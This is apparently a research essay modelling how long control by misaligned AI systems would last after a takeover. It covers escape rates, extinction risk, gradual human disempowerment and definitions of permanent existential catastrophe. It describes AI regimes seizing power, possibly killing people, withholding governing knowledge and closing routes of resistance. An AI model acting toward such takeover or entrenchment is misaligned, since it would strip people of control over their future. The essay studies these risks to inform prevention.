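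Shared shocks, which threaten every copy of a system at once, are the strongest reason to doubt that an escape rate would fall all the way to zero. Sandberg and Armstrong show that if copies failed independently, an entity would need surprisingly few of them to have a good chance of surviving forever. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, and the survivors replace any losses before the next year. An entity that starts with two copies and adds one whenever its age grows tenfold would have eight after a million years and fourteen after a trillion. Its chance of never losing them all at once is about 99.9%. But Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks to dominate in practice, and they note that surviving forever is impossible if such a risk never shrinks towards zero.

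Suppose that, in the falling-rate example, shared shocks keep the escape rate at or above one in a million per year. The chance that AI control still holds is then about 22% after a million years and close to zero after ten million, compared with 61% without the shocks. An AI regime could reduce many shared risks by spreading into space, diversifying its software and watching for threats. Whether it could keep reducing them forever is unknown and can't be determined from the argument for redundancy.

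### Would the end of AI control put people back in charge?

A shock that destroyed an AI regime might not return power to people. Another group of AI systems could replace it, civilization could collapse with nobody in charge, or people could die out. The rate at which AI regimes fall is therefore an upper limit on the escape rate.

Human extinction would make it impossible for people to regain control. Greenblatt guesses that a misaligned takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years, and that, on average, about half of all people now living would die. Spread evenly over 300 years, a 25% risk would be an extinction rate of about 0.001 per year. But most of the causes Greenblatt considers would act early, during the takeover or the industrial expansion that followed, so a large initial risk fits the estimate better than a constant annual rate.

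Greenblatt expects survivors mainly because AI systems would give up little by keeping people alive. Doing so would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough. That preference might not protect people if rival AI systems were in an industrial race and could not coordinate, or if killing people helped them keep power. One reader put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, which would make extinction much more likely.

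Survival would not give people the means to govern. Greenblatt notes that AI systems with only a slight wish to keep people alive might put them in a shelter while destroying the biosphere outside. Even people living comfortably could come to depend on AI systems for food, power and medicine. A shock that disabled those systems would then remove both the rulers and much of what kept people alive.

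People's ability to run institutions could also fade. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild human capacity through their normal processes. In the paper's model, capacity falls by up to 8% a year, in proportion to how much institutions delegate decisions to AI, and by another 9% a year if people do not use it. With complete delegation and no practice, it would fall by 17% a year, to about 6% of its starting level after 15 years.

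In Sahoo's baseline case, the threshold comes 15 to 20 years after the decline begins. It comes after 40 to 50 years with slow erosion and 8 to 12 years with fast erosion. Standard protections, such as formal ways to contest AI decisions, delay reaching the threshold by 5 to 10 years in most runs. Only a thorough redesign of government, with protected budgets and some decisions reserved for human deliberation, prevents reaching it.

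The equation behind these figures has no term for rebuilding capacity, so the model assumes irreversibility and cannot test it. The evidence for the rates of decline is also thin. One of the works Sahoo cites for monthly skill loss is a paper on short-term memory whose title reports no decay over time. Sahoo also offers a historical test, in which inflation-adjusted US federal spending on prevention fell from about $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. That is consistent with governments neglecting prevention, but it does not measure whether people could still govern if they had to.

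The threshold also describes a different situation from recovery after AI rule. Sahoo argues that rebuilding becomes infeasible because human institutions would have to compete for resources with more efficient AI systems. If those systems failed, that competition would end, and people could start again from books, surviving equipment and whatever skills they had kept. But after a century of AI control, nobody who had governed before it would still be alive, and the AI systems might have had reasons to keep knowledge of how to govern from people.

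Despite these weaknesses, a gradual loss of human capacity could make AI control permanent even if every AI regime eventually fell. Suppose that people survive throughout and that AI regimes fall at a constant rate of 0.01 per year, or once a century on average. The escape rate is then 0.01 times the chance that people, rather than other AI systems, take over when a regime falls. If that chance starts at 100% and shrinks at a rate of 0.02 per year, the result is the same as in the falling-rate example, and people have a 61% chance of never regaining control. If it shrinks by 17% a year, as capacity does in Sahoo's baseline case under complete delegation and disuse, people have a roughly 95% chance of never regaining control. All of these rates are assumptions.

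## How long would escape take, and can the wait be estimated?

If regaining power is the only way out of AI control and the escape rate μ is constant, the mean wait is 1/μ. The actual wait could be far shorter or longer than this mean, and uncertainty about μ widens the range much further.

### The mean, the median and the spread

The chance that AI control lasts longer than t years is e^(−μt). This equals one half when t is ln 2/μ, so the median wait is about 0.69/μ. The mean wait is 1/μ, which is longer than the median because a few very long waits raise it. The standard deviation is also 1/μ.

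With an assumed escape rate μ of 10⁻⁶ per year, the mean wait is a million years and the median is 693,000. There is a 5% chance of escape within 51,000 years and a 5% chance that AI control lasts more than 3 million years.

Escape could happen early even with a mean wait of a million years, because the rate is the same every year. The chance of escape is 0.01% in the first century and 1% in the first 10,000 years. The first century is slightly more likely than any later one to contain the escape, because escape in a later century requires that none happened before it.

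### When the rate itself is uncertain

Nobody knows μ even to within a factor of a thousand. Suppose, purely for illustration, that μ is equally likely to lie in any factor of ten between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³ per year. The average rate is then

(10⁻³ − 10⁻⁹)/ln(10⁶) ≈ 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year,

and the average wait is

(10⁹ − 10³)/ln(10⁶) ≈ 72 million years.

These two averages lead to very different ideas of a typical wait:

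| Summary | Years |
|---|---|
| One over the average rate | 14,000 |
| Median wait | 560,000 |
| Mean wait at the middle rate, 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| Average wait | 72 million |

Rates between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ per year, the highest tenfold range, contribute 90% of the average rate, while those between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸, the lowest, contribute 90% of the average wait. The average rate is the right one to use for the near future. It gives a 0.7% chance of escape in the first century, which is almost exactly correct, whereas the middle rate would give 0.01%. Over long periods, however, the average rate is badly wrong, because it implies that AI control would almost certainly end within 100,000 years, when the actual chance that it lasts longer than a million years is 46%.

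The average wait depends mostly on where the modeller sets the lower limit for μ. Lowering that limit from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² raises the average wait from 72 million years to 48 billion, but reduces the chance of escape in the first century only from 0.7% to 0.5%. The lower limit is also the hardest part to defend. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney considers a similar rate, for events that would wipe out the long-term effects of something people do today, and sees no clear reason to exclude values as low as 10⁻²⁰ per year.

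If there is any chance that μ is exactly zero, the average wait is infinite, but the median can still be finite. With a 10% chance that μ is zero, and the same range as before for the other 90%, the median is about 1.2 million years. With a 30% chance, it is about 11 million years. At 50% or more, the median is infinite too.

The average can also be infinite when every possible rate is above zero. Statisticians often describe an uncertain rate with a gamma distribution, which has a shape k and a scale θ, and an average of kθ. Averaging e^(−μt) over this distribution gives

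P(AI control lasts longer than t) = (1 + θt)^(−k).

For large t this is close to (θt)^(−k), which is a power law. An exponential tail multiplies the chance by the same factor for every additional million years, whereas a power law does so only each time t doubles. The average wait is 1/(θ(k − 1)) if k is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. The table compares a known rate of 10⁻⁶ with a gamma distribution that has the same average (k = 1 and θ = 10⁻⁶):

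| Years | Chance that AI control still holds, known rate | Same chance, uncertain rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 50% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 9% |
| 100 million | effectively zero | 1% |

A modeller who is unsure of μ should therefore give the chance of escape within several periods, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years, along with the median wait and a wide range. In the example with six factors of ten, the middle 90% of waits runs from about 840 years to 410 million years. Modellers should report the probability that μ is exactly zero separately, because any such probability makes the average wait infinite. If they report an average wait, they should state the lower limit they assumed for μ.

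Tarsney commits to only one point on a distribution, such as a probability of at least one in a thousand that the rate is 10⁻⁶ or lower, and so avoids specifying its extremes. The same method works for waits. Anyone who gives at least a one in a thousand chance to an escape rate of 10⁻⁹ or lower is committed to an average wait of at least a million years, however they distribute the remaining probability.

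### Why long survival looks like growing security

When μ is uncertain, the chance of escape in the next year falls as AI control continues, even if each possible μ is constant. Tarsney explains why in a footnote. If no event has happened for a long time, the rate is probably low, so each uneventful year shifts belief towards the lower rates. In the example with six factors of ten, the chance of escape in the coming year changes as follows:

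| Years of AI control so far | Chance of escape in the coming year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 6.3 million |

Lenders see the same effect in mortgage pools. The borrowers quickest to refinance leave first, so the pool's repayment rate falls. *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models* (2026) shows that if borrowers' repayment rates follow a gamma distribution with shape k and scale θ, the pool's rate after t years is kθ/(1 + θt), with the factor common to all borrowers set to 1. An observer who saw only total repayments could not tell this pool from one of identical borrowers who all became slower to repay.

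AI control that actually grew more secure could therefore produce the same record. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) contains a construction that can exactly reproduce the probabilities in the previous section's falling-rate example, including the 61% chance that people never escape, without any change in a regime's security. The paper is about human mortality, where the risk of death falls during childhood. In its model, each person has a random number of clocks, all with the same constant rate, and dies when the first one rings. People with many clocks tend to die early, so the survivors have fewer on average, and the group's death rate falls although no individual's risk does.

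To match the falling-rate example, each AI regime would have an average of 0.5 clocks, each ringing at a rate of 0.02 per year. About 61% of regimes would have no clock and never end, 30% would have one clock and a mean wait of 50 years, and 9% would have two or more clocks. Both accounts give the same chance of escape by any date, so no record of how long regimes lasted could distinguish between them.

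If a regime's security really grows over time, people living under AI control have a better chance of regaining power with an early attempt than a late one. If regimes just differ in how secure they are, waiting does not harm anyone's chances, and 61% of regimes are hopeless from the start. To tell which account is closer to the truth, people would need evidence from inside the regime, such as whether its rulers were closing off routes that opponents had used before.

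### What zero escapes can show

AI has never been in control, so there are no escapes to count and no years in which one could have occurred. Even if it had been, a run of years without escape would provide little information about a very low escape rate.

If the chance of escape is p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3, so higher values of p are hard to reconcile with n years without an escape. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives this derivation of the "rule of three", which medical researchers use for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), the classic discussion is a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events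 does not show that the risk is zero.

A century of AI control without an escape would therefore rule out only rates above about 3% per year. Showing that μ was below one in a million per year would take three million years without an escape. Researchers in a drug trial can gather evidence faster by studying many patients at once. Similarly, 30,000 independent AI regimes observed for a century would supply three million years of evidence, but a worldwide takeover would produce only one regime.

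A longer record would lower the upper limit on μ but never show that μ was zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the example of an event with a 0.5% chance of occurring in each of 1,000 trials. There is a 0.67% chance that it never occurs, in which case the usual estimate of its probability is wrongly zero. The paper instead proposes that after 299 trials in a row without the event, one can say that its chance per trial is probably below 1%. A claim that AI control is absorbing therefore needs an argument about how the regime works, because counting years cannot establish it.

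Forecasters often want a single probability instead of an upper limit, and many use Laplace's rule of succession. After S events in T trials, the rule gives the next trial a chance of (S + 1)/(T + 2). Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, point out that the answer depends on what counts as a trial. If a region has had no earthquakes for a decade, the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3 if the decade is one trial, but 11/21 if each year is a trial. Cutting time into ever smaller pieces leads to the formula they recommend. After T years without an event, the chance of no event in the next t years is

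(1 + t/T)^(−1).

This is the gamma formula with k = 1 and θ = 1/T, so the median further wait is T and the average is infinite. For an AI regime that had lasted a century, it gives a 50% chance of escape in the next century. Assuming instead that μ is equally likely to lie in any of the six factors of ten gives 0.7% from the same evidence. The seventyfold difference comes entirely from the two methods' prior assumptions.

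Sevilla and Erdil's formula in effect adds one imaginary event to the data, which makes very low rates unlikely. They warn that it works badly when the observation period is short and there is reason to expect a long wait. Both would be true soon after a takeover. On the first day of AI control, the formula would predict an escape within days. The forum post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes a similar criticism of the original rule, which gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance in the first time step.

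Laplace's rule also assumes that the rate is not exactly zero, so no amount of evidence could make an absorbing state credible. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative that reserves some probability for the event never happening, which Wagenmakers and colleagues (2023) discuss in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to μ being zero and spreads the rest over the same six factors of ten. A century without escape would raise the 10% to 10.06%, a million years to 20%, and a billion years to 87%. People could therefore live their whole lives under AI control without learning whether it is absorbing.

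### What history can and cannot supply

With no direct record, a forecaster might turn to human institutions. Autocracies are the closest political comparison, since they also hold power against many people's wishes. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years. Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives any regime an even chance of doubling its current age. Uhlig and colleagues found that the lifespans of political regimes, including democracies, follow a power law with roughly the same property.

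Estimates based on past autocracies could make escape from AI control look too easy, because AI rulers would not age or depend on human soldiers who might change sides. Many fallen autocracies also gave way to new ones, so autocracies fell more often than their subjects gained power. The estimates could also make escape look too hard, because human rulers could draw on thousands of years of experience in holding power and their regimes did not run on copies of the same software. A new kind of regime run by AIs that share a flaw might fall sooner than a typical dictatorship.

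The rule of three can't establish lower collapse rates from institutions that people single out for their age, such as the Catholic Church. The Church is nearly 2,000 years old, so the rule would put its yearly chance of collapse below 3/2,000, or 0.15%. But suppose that 1,000 institutions were founded 2,000 years ago and each had a constant collapse rate of 0.3% per year. Two or three of them would still exist today, and applying the rule to a survivor would give an upper limit of half the true rate. A fair estimate has to include the institutions that disappeared, many of which left no records.

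An institution can also survive after losing control. The Church has outlived most of its political power, including its rule over much of central Italy. An AI regime that survived like this, without authority over people who didn't want it, would no longer count as AI control.

Another approach is to divide escape into steps that have precedents, such as a crisis within the regime, an organized opposition and the ability to govern afterwards, and multiply their probabilities. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood...* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews how such methods have performed for existential risks. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk that experiments with influenza would cause a pandemic, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread. Their results differed by more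 than seven orders of magnitude, although they had records of actual laboratory accidents to work from. For a severe solar storm, which has some historical record, one scientist quoted in the paper could conclude only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

Beard and colleagues also mention Gordon Woo's suggestion that analysts should study near misses when an event is very rare. Under AI control, escape attempts that almost succeeded would be more informative than the fact that nobody had escaped. They would still be hard to interpret, since the regime might have fixed the weakness an attempt exposed.

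### A warning from data storage

Engineers who design data storage have long argued over a figure much like the mean escape time. Mean time to data loss is the average time until so many disks in a group have failed that some data is gone for good. In the simplest version, a group of n disks can survive one failure, but it loses data if another disk fails before the system has rebuilt the first. If each disk lasts L hours on average and a rebuild takes R hours, and R is much smaller than L, then

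mean time to data loss ≈ L²/(n(n − 1)R).

With eight disks, an assumed average life of 500,000 hours and a rebuild time of 24 hours, the result is about 21,000 years. Even the assumed average life is 57 years, far longer than anyone keeps a disk in use.

*Mean time to meaningless* (Greenan, Plank and Wylie, 2010) criticizes estimates of mean time to data loss, including a published figure of 1,400 years for one archive. It argues that the underlying model makes false assumptions, since disks do not fail at a constant rate and a rebuild has a minimum duration. A memoryless model also treats all the disks as new once one has been replaced, and it discards the progress of a rebuild when another disk fails. The paper also objects that the average covers an infinite future, while a designer needs to know what could happen in the first ten years. It proposes reporting the average amount of data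 lost per terabyte of capacity within a stated period. For one eight-disk system with a mean time to data loss of 37.6 years, the expected loss is about 14 bytes per terabyte over ten years.

Other engineers defend the mean. Iliadis and Venkatesan (2014), in *Expected Annual Fraction of Data Loss as a Metric for Data Storage Reliability*, show that assuming a constant failure rate matters less than critics suppose, because when rebuilds are short compared with disk lifetimes, the mean time to data loss depends on a disk's average life and hardly at all on how its failure rate changes with age. They consider the mean useful for comparing designs. According to *RAID Organizations for Improved Reliability and Performance* (2023), they also defended it in 2015 against Elerath and Schindler, who had argued that such models make storage look unrealistically reliable. The disagreement is mostly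 about whether to read the mean as a number of years, since Iliadis and Venkatesan also warn that the actual time to data loss may differ greatly from it, and Greenan and colleagues accept that it may help with quick comparisons.

The mean can also mislead about the early period in a predictable direction. An earlier paper that Ahmed Amer co-wrote compared estimates based on the mean with exact solutions of the same Markov models, and found that the estimates significantly understated the short-term reliability of disk arrays. A new array starts with every disk working, so it is safer at first than on average. A new AI regime might well start in the opposite condition, with its rivals still armed and its institutions unfinished. An escape rate correct for the settled regime would then understate the chance of early escape.

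Better data solves only part of the problem. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) analysed the records of 504,624 drives, of which 31,881 failed. Statistical models that made similar three-year forecasts differed by up to 18 percentage points on the share of drives that would survive fifteen years. Different assumptions about future trends in the failure rate changed that share by up to 27 points. Only 2% of the recorded operating time came from drives more than eight years old, so the data could not show which long-term forecast was right.

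Amer and Long also found that distinguishing between drive models improved forecasts more than refining the shape of the lifetime curve. Forecast ranges meant to contain 95% of yearly failure counts contained only 44% until the analysis allowed for unusually good and bad years that affect many drives at once. Forecasts of escape would also have to account for differences between possible regimes and for events that affect a whole regime at once, but without half a million cases to learn from.

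A constant μ for AI control depends on assumptions about which systems rule, what technology they have and what people can do. Those assumptions might hold for decades or centuries, but they are unlikely to hold for a million years. Ismam's 194-year average time to catastrophe has a milder form of this weakness, because it also relies on years beyond those its inputs cover. An escape rate of 10⁻⁶ per year is more useful for describing the near future, where it means a 1 in 10,000 chance of escape per century for as long as the assumptions hold. If a precaution taken before a takeover doubled the rate, that chance would rise to 2 in 10,000, and this comparison does not require the assumptions to hold for a million years.

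## When is it right to call AI control permanent?

At an assumed escape rate of one in a million per year, AI control would almost certainly outlast everyone now alive but end within 500 million years. Whether that counts as permanent depends on the definition. Writers on existential risk use several definitions, few of which require an escape rate of exactly zero.

### Definitions of existential catastrophe

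The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in this sense in 2002, according to the forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. His best-known definition, from 2013, covers risks that threaten either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". AI control over surviving people would have to meet the second condition, so whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends heavily on what "permanent" means.

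In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) tested this wording on an imaginary totalitarian regime that uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. They argue that most of the damage came when the regime took power, even though it did not last forever. In the three-state model, such a regime has an escape rate μ of zero but a nonzero extinction rate ε. A takeover can therefore be permanent for people even if AI control is not an absorbing state.

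The second regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord find Bostrom's definition unclear in this case. If the takeover does not count as an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out something that people have the same reasons to prevent. If it does count and people later escape, the loss was not permanent after all. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. An escape would then be a "eucatastrophe", or a large gain in expected value, and losing the slight chance of escape would be a second catastrophe.

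Ord (2020) returned to the language of potential in *The Precipice*. Losing it means being locked into a bad set of futures, which could be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilization survives with little or no value. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a passage in which Ord counts cases with "some remote chance of recovery" as unrecoverable and deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Ord used stronger language in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, describing a "world in chains" that could destroy humanity's potential ever to get out.

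In an example from *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), a global dictatorship has about a 1% chance of being overthrown before humanity dies out. Greaves still counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe.

The escape rate implied by that 1% depends on how long people would otherwise survive under AI control. If they would survive for 500 million years, a constant escape rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per year would give them a 1% chance of escape. If they faced extinction at a constant rate of 10⁻⁴ per year, they would need an escape rate of about 10⁻⁶ per year for the same chance. Both examples use assumed rates, and their escape rates differ by a factor of about 50,000.

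Greaves also separates definitions based on what actually happens from definitions based on what was likely. If a catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, people living under AI control could never be sure that the takeover was a catastrophe, because AI control might still prove short-lived. A definition based on expected value avoids this problem because it classifies the takeover by the prospects it left people with, whatever happens afterwards.

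### Definitions of lock-in and permanent disempowerment

Lock-in is a related idea, but it can be good or bad. Ord describes it as the point at which key aspects of civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject this definition because it depends on who might make the change and what options they have. Those questions are hard to answer about beings designed to dislike certain changes.

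They base their own account on probability. A feature of the world is stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time, and lock-in happens when the range of likely long-term outcomes shrinks sharply. Lock-in of values that ends after millions of years still counts if it greatly affects the value of the future. For example, values might persist for a billion years, until an encounter with aliens. They call lock-in permanent only if it lasts until the civilization ends.

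The relevant probability is the one that a very well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilizations. This matters when people are unsure of μ. Suppose someone gives AI control a 50% chance of lasting a million years. If μ is known to be about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per year, the observer would also say 50%, so AI control would not be locked in on that timescale. If μ is instead equally likely to be 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻³ per year, the observer, who knows which, would put the chance at either nearly 100% or nearly zero. There is then a 50% chance that AI control is locked in.

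Lock-in may also have no clear date if a regime becomes more secure over time. In the earlier falling-rate example, when the takeover happens, people have a 39% chance of ever escaping. If they are still under AI control 50 years later, their chance is 17%, and after a century it is 6.5%. They lose most of their chance of escape without any single event that could be called a second catastrophe.

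A fall in the escape rate μ is different from the discovery that μ was always low. In another of Greaves's examples, a resistance movement keeps hoping to overthrow a dictatorship, and only the regime's inner circle knows that this is impossible. If the public found out, its estimate of μ would fall, but μ would not change. Greaves would prefer a definition that dates the catastrophe to the takeover and treats the discovery only as evidence of it.

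Sienicki and Sienicki set two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over civilization's long-term direction, and realistic means of restoring it must be permanently absent. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why those means would stay unavailable, because a low estimated chance of recovery does not meet the second condition by itself. If researchers have shown only that people would not recover by some date, Sienicki and Sienicki want them to report exactly that.

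### Four meanings of "permanent"

Behind these definitions are four different claims about AI control, which can be true or false independently of one another to a large extent.

| Claim | In the model |
|---|---|
| Escape is impossible | μ is exactly zero |
| Escape is unlikely within a stated period T | μT is much smaller than 1 |
| People cannot bring about an escape | the part of μ that comes from people's own efforts is close to zero |
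| Most of the future's value is lost even if escape comes | depends on μ, on how long civilization could last and on what remains after an escape |

Escape from AI control can be possible and still never happen. In the falling-rate example, it never happens in 61% of futures. In those futures, it would be correct in hindsight to call AI control permanent, even though it was never absorbing.

A claim that escape is unlikely has to specify a period. If the escape rate is μ per year and μT is small, the chance of escape within T years is very close to μT. Being 99% sure that AI control will last the whole period therefore requires μT to be about 0.01 or less. An escape rate of 10⁻⁶ per year meets this requirement for periods up to about 10,000 years. A period of a million years would require a rate of about 10⁻⁸, and a trillion years would require about 10⁻¹⁴.

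Whether people can bring about an escape is a separate question, because they might regain power without causing it, for example if the AI systems break down or decide to hand power back. Suppose that people's own efforts contribute 10⁻⁸ per year to the escape rate and all other causes contribute 99 × 10⁻⁸. The total is 10⁻⁶ per year, so people will probably regain power within a million years, but only one escape in a hundred will result from their own efforts. Under Ord's account of lock-in, one could reasonably say that AI control is almost impossible for them to change, but under Finnveden and colleagues' account it is not locked in for millions of years.

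Conversely, people might be able to shut down the ruling systems if everyone acted on the same day, but have almost no chance of escape because they never manage to coordinate. Greaves raises a similar objection to measuring humanity's potential by what it could achieve if it followed the best possible course. Locked-in dictatorships are worrying because nobody expects people to follow that course.

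A claim about what people can do must also specify which people. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which one group may have while another does not. A few engineers with access to the ruling systems might take power back for themselves when nobody else could.

The claim about lost value depends least on duration. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and makes them all live in torment, with life returning to normal by 2200. With enough victims, this could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. Greaves suggests that a definition might require permanence to exclude such cases, since in all the realistic cases the losses continue for the rest of humanity's future.

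Permanent AI control need not be an existential catastrophe. Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, replacing humanity could be acceptable if the new beings were also intelligent and sentient. Bostrom's definition refers to the potential of intelligent life from Earth, which could include AI systems. A flourishing AI civilization could therefore disempower people permanently without necessarily destroying most of the future's value.

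### One escape rate under different definitions

If the escape rate from AI control is 10⁻⁶ per year and there is no other exit, the chance of escape is 0.01% in a century and 63% in a million years. If we also assume that civilization could last 500 million years, escape is practically certain over that period, because the chance that AI control lasts that long is less than one in 10^217 (e^(−500)).

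| Standard | Does this case qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zero escape rate | No | The rate is positive |
| Escape unlikely within a century | Yes | The chance is 0.01% |
| Bostrom's permanent destruction of potential | No, on a natural reading | People almost certainly regain power with most of the future left |
| Ord's destruction of potential | No | The chance of recovery is far from remote |
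| Cotton-Barratt and Ord's loss of expected value | Probably not | The average wait is 0.2% of the future |
| Finnveden and colleagues' lock-in | No | AI control has a 37% chance of lasting one million years and a 5% chance of lasting three million |
| Sienicki and Sienicki's permanent disempowerment | The rate alone does not settle it | It depends on whether people have realistic means of restoration |

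The conclusions about potential and expected value assume that people who escape AI control stay in control and still have most of civilization's resources. If AI systems had used up those resources, or soon took over again, the loss could be much larger than an estimate based on the average time to escape.

These verdicts also depend on assuming that civilization could last 500 million years. If it could last only 10,000, the same escape rate would give people just a 1% chance of ever escaping, as in Greaves's dictatorship. The takeover would then count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, and almost certainly under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. MacAskill uses a similar relative standard in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, where he looks for effects that would last, on average, for a meaningful fraction of civilization's life.

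### Should modellers set the escape rate to zero?

An absorbing model is reasonable for questions about a human lifetime, such as whether someone's children would live to see AI control end, and it has one fewer unknown parameter. If the escape rate is 10⁻⁶ per year, treating AI control as absorbing overstates its chance of lasting a century by about one part in ten thousand. Even with the wide range of rates assumed in the previous section, the chance of escape in the first century was only 0.7%. Errors in the takeover rate are likely to be far larger.

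PauseAI's *Why an AI takeover could be very likely*, a page by a group that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, lists "A successful takeover is permanent" as a premise. It supports this mainly by arguing that an AI system in control could stop other AI systems from taking over. That argument covers only one way for a regime to fall and leaves out others, such as internal breakdown and shocks that hit every copy of a system at once. But the group's conclusion that nobody should build such AI would hardly change if the premise were only that a takeover would last a thousand years.

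Assuming a zero escape rate becomes a problem when someone applies the model to a longer horizon. The post on Holden Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, defines lock-in as key things about society being fixed "indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years". A model's accuracy over a century doesn't support a claim about billions of years. Over a billion years, an escape rate of 10⁻⁶ per year makes escape practically certain, while a rate of 10⁻¹² leaves only a 0.1% chance of it. An absorbing model treats both rates as zero, so its users may not notice that they have assumed a rate much closer to 10⁻¹².

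Setting μ to zero also treats AI control over living people the same way as extinction, although only extinction leaves nobody to regain power. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that if people survive a takeover, calling it permanent requires evidence beyond what established the original harm.

Takeovers would also differ in how hard they are to reverse. Suppose there is a 6% chance of a takeover that people could reverse and a 4% chance of one that they could not. Given a takeover, the chance that it is irreversible is 40%. If new safeguards then cut the first risk from 6% to 1% and leave the second unchanged, this chance rises to 80%, although people are safer overall. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this effect and recommend comparing the joint risks. Here, the joint risk that a takeover happens and is irreversible stays at 4%. A modeller who set μ to zero for every takeover would wrongly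 conclude that the safeguards halve the risk of permanent AI control, from 10% to 5%.

### Does physics make permanence impossible?

One could object that only extinction could be strictly permanent, because physical limits will eventually end any regime. Finnveden and colleagues accept that usable resources will run out, and Greaves notes that the heat death of the universe makes human extinction inevitable.

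The heat-death objection shows that AI control must eventually end, but not that people will ever regain power, because nobody will be left to hold power once the last usable energy is gone. In the three-state model, heat death adds to the rate of leaving AI control but contributes nothing to μ.

Even extinction is not strictly permanent if any physical possibility of reversal counts. Greaves points out that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom. If "potential" meant the value of the best future that remains possible, no event would reduce it, and there could be no existential catastrophes. Greaves concludes that the definition must account for how probable each future is.

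Heat death would end human control too, so a fairer comparison is with how long human control could otherwise have lasted. AI control is then permanent if people do not regain power within that time, and a forecaster can justifiably call it permanent in advance if escape within that time is very unlikely. If human control could have lasted 500 million years and the chance of escape must be at most 1%, a constant escape rate would have to be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per year or lower. As with a rate of zero, only an argument about how the AI regime works could support a rate that low. A forecaster without such an argument can still say that AI control would probably outlast everyone now alive.

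## Does the choice of model change what preventing a takeover is worth?

The choice of model can change the value of preventing a takeover a hundredfold or hardly at all, depending on how long people would keep control after preventing it.

### How the difference fades

Imagine two worlds that are alike except that people are in control of one and AI systems are in control of the other. Let d(t) be the gap between their probabilities of human control at time t, which starts at 1. In both worlds, the probability p of AI control changes at the rate λ − (λ + μ)p. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

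d′(t) = −(λ + μ)d(t), so d(t) = e^(−(λ + μ)t).

The gap fades because people might lose control in one world or regain it in the other. After either event, both worlds are in the same state and have the same prospects. The chance that neither has happened by time t is e^(−(λ + μ)t).

If human control is better than AI control by v per year, adding up v × d(t) over an unlimited future gives

value of prevention = v/(λ + μ).

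Prevention is therefore worth as much as 1/(λ + μ) years of human control in place of AI control. With the rates assumed in earlier examples, the values are:

| Assumed takeover rate λ | Value if μ = 0 | Value if μ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 999 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million years | 990,000 years |

Allowing for escape lowers the value of preventing a takeover by 0.1% in the first row and by a factor of about 100 in the second. In general, the value in the absorbing model is 1 + μ/λ times the value in the metastable one. A small escape rate therefore matters only if human control would last a long time.

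The danger could still be high today, so suppose again that λ stays at 0.001 for 1,000 years and then drops to 10⁻⁸. Preventing a takeover now is worth about 37 million years in the absorbing model and 360,000 in the metastable one. Each figure is about 37% of its counterpart in the second row, because there is a 63% chance of a later takeover before the danger falls.

Escape matters less if people can go extinct under AI control. Suppose the extinction rate ε is 10⁻⁵ per year and AI control is worth no more than extinction. If μ is 10⁻⁶, people have a 1 in 11 chance of regaining control before they die out. If λ is 10⁻⁸, the possibility of escape lowers the value of prevention over a few million years by only about 9%. Over an unlimited future it doesn't lower it at all, because people who keep control today will eventually lose it and then have the same 1 in 11 chance of regaining it.

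### A model of persistent differences

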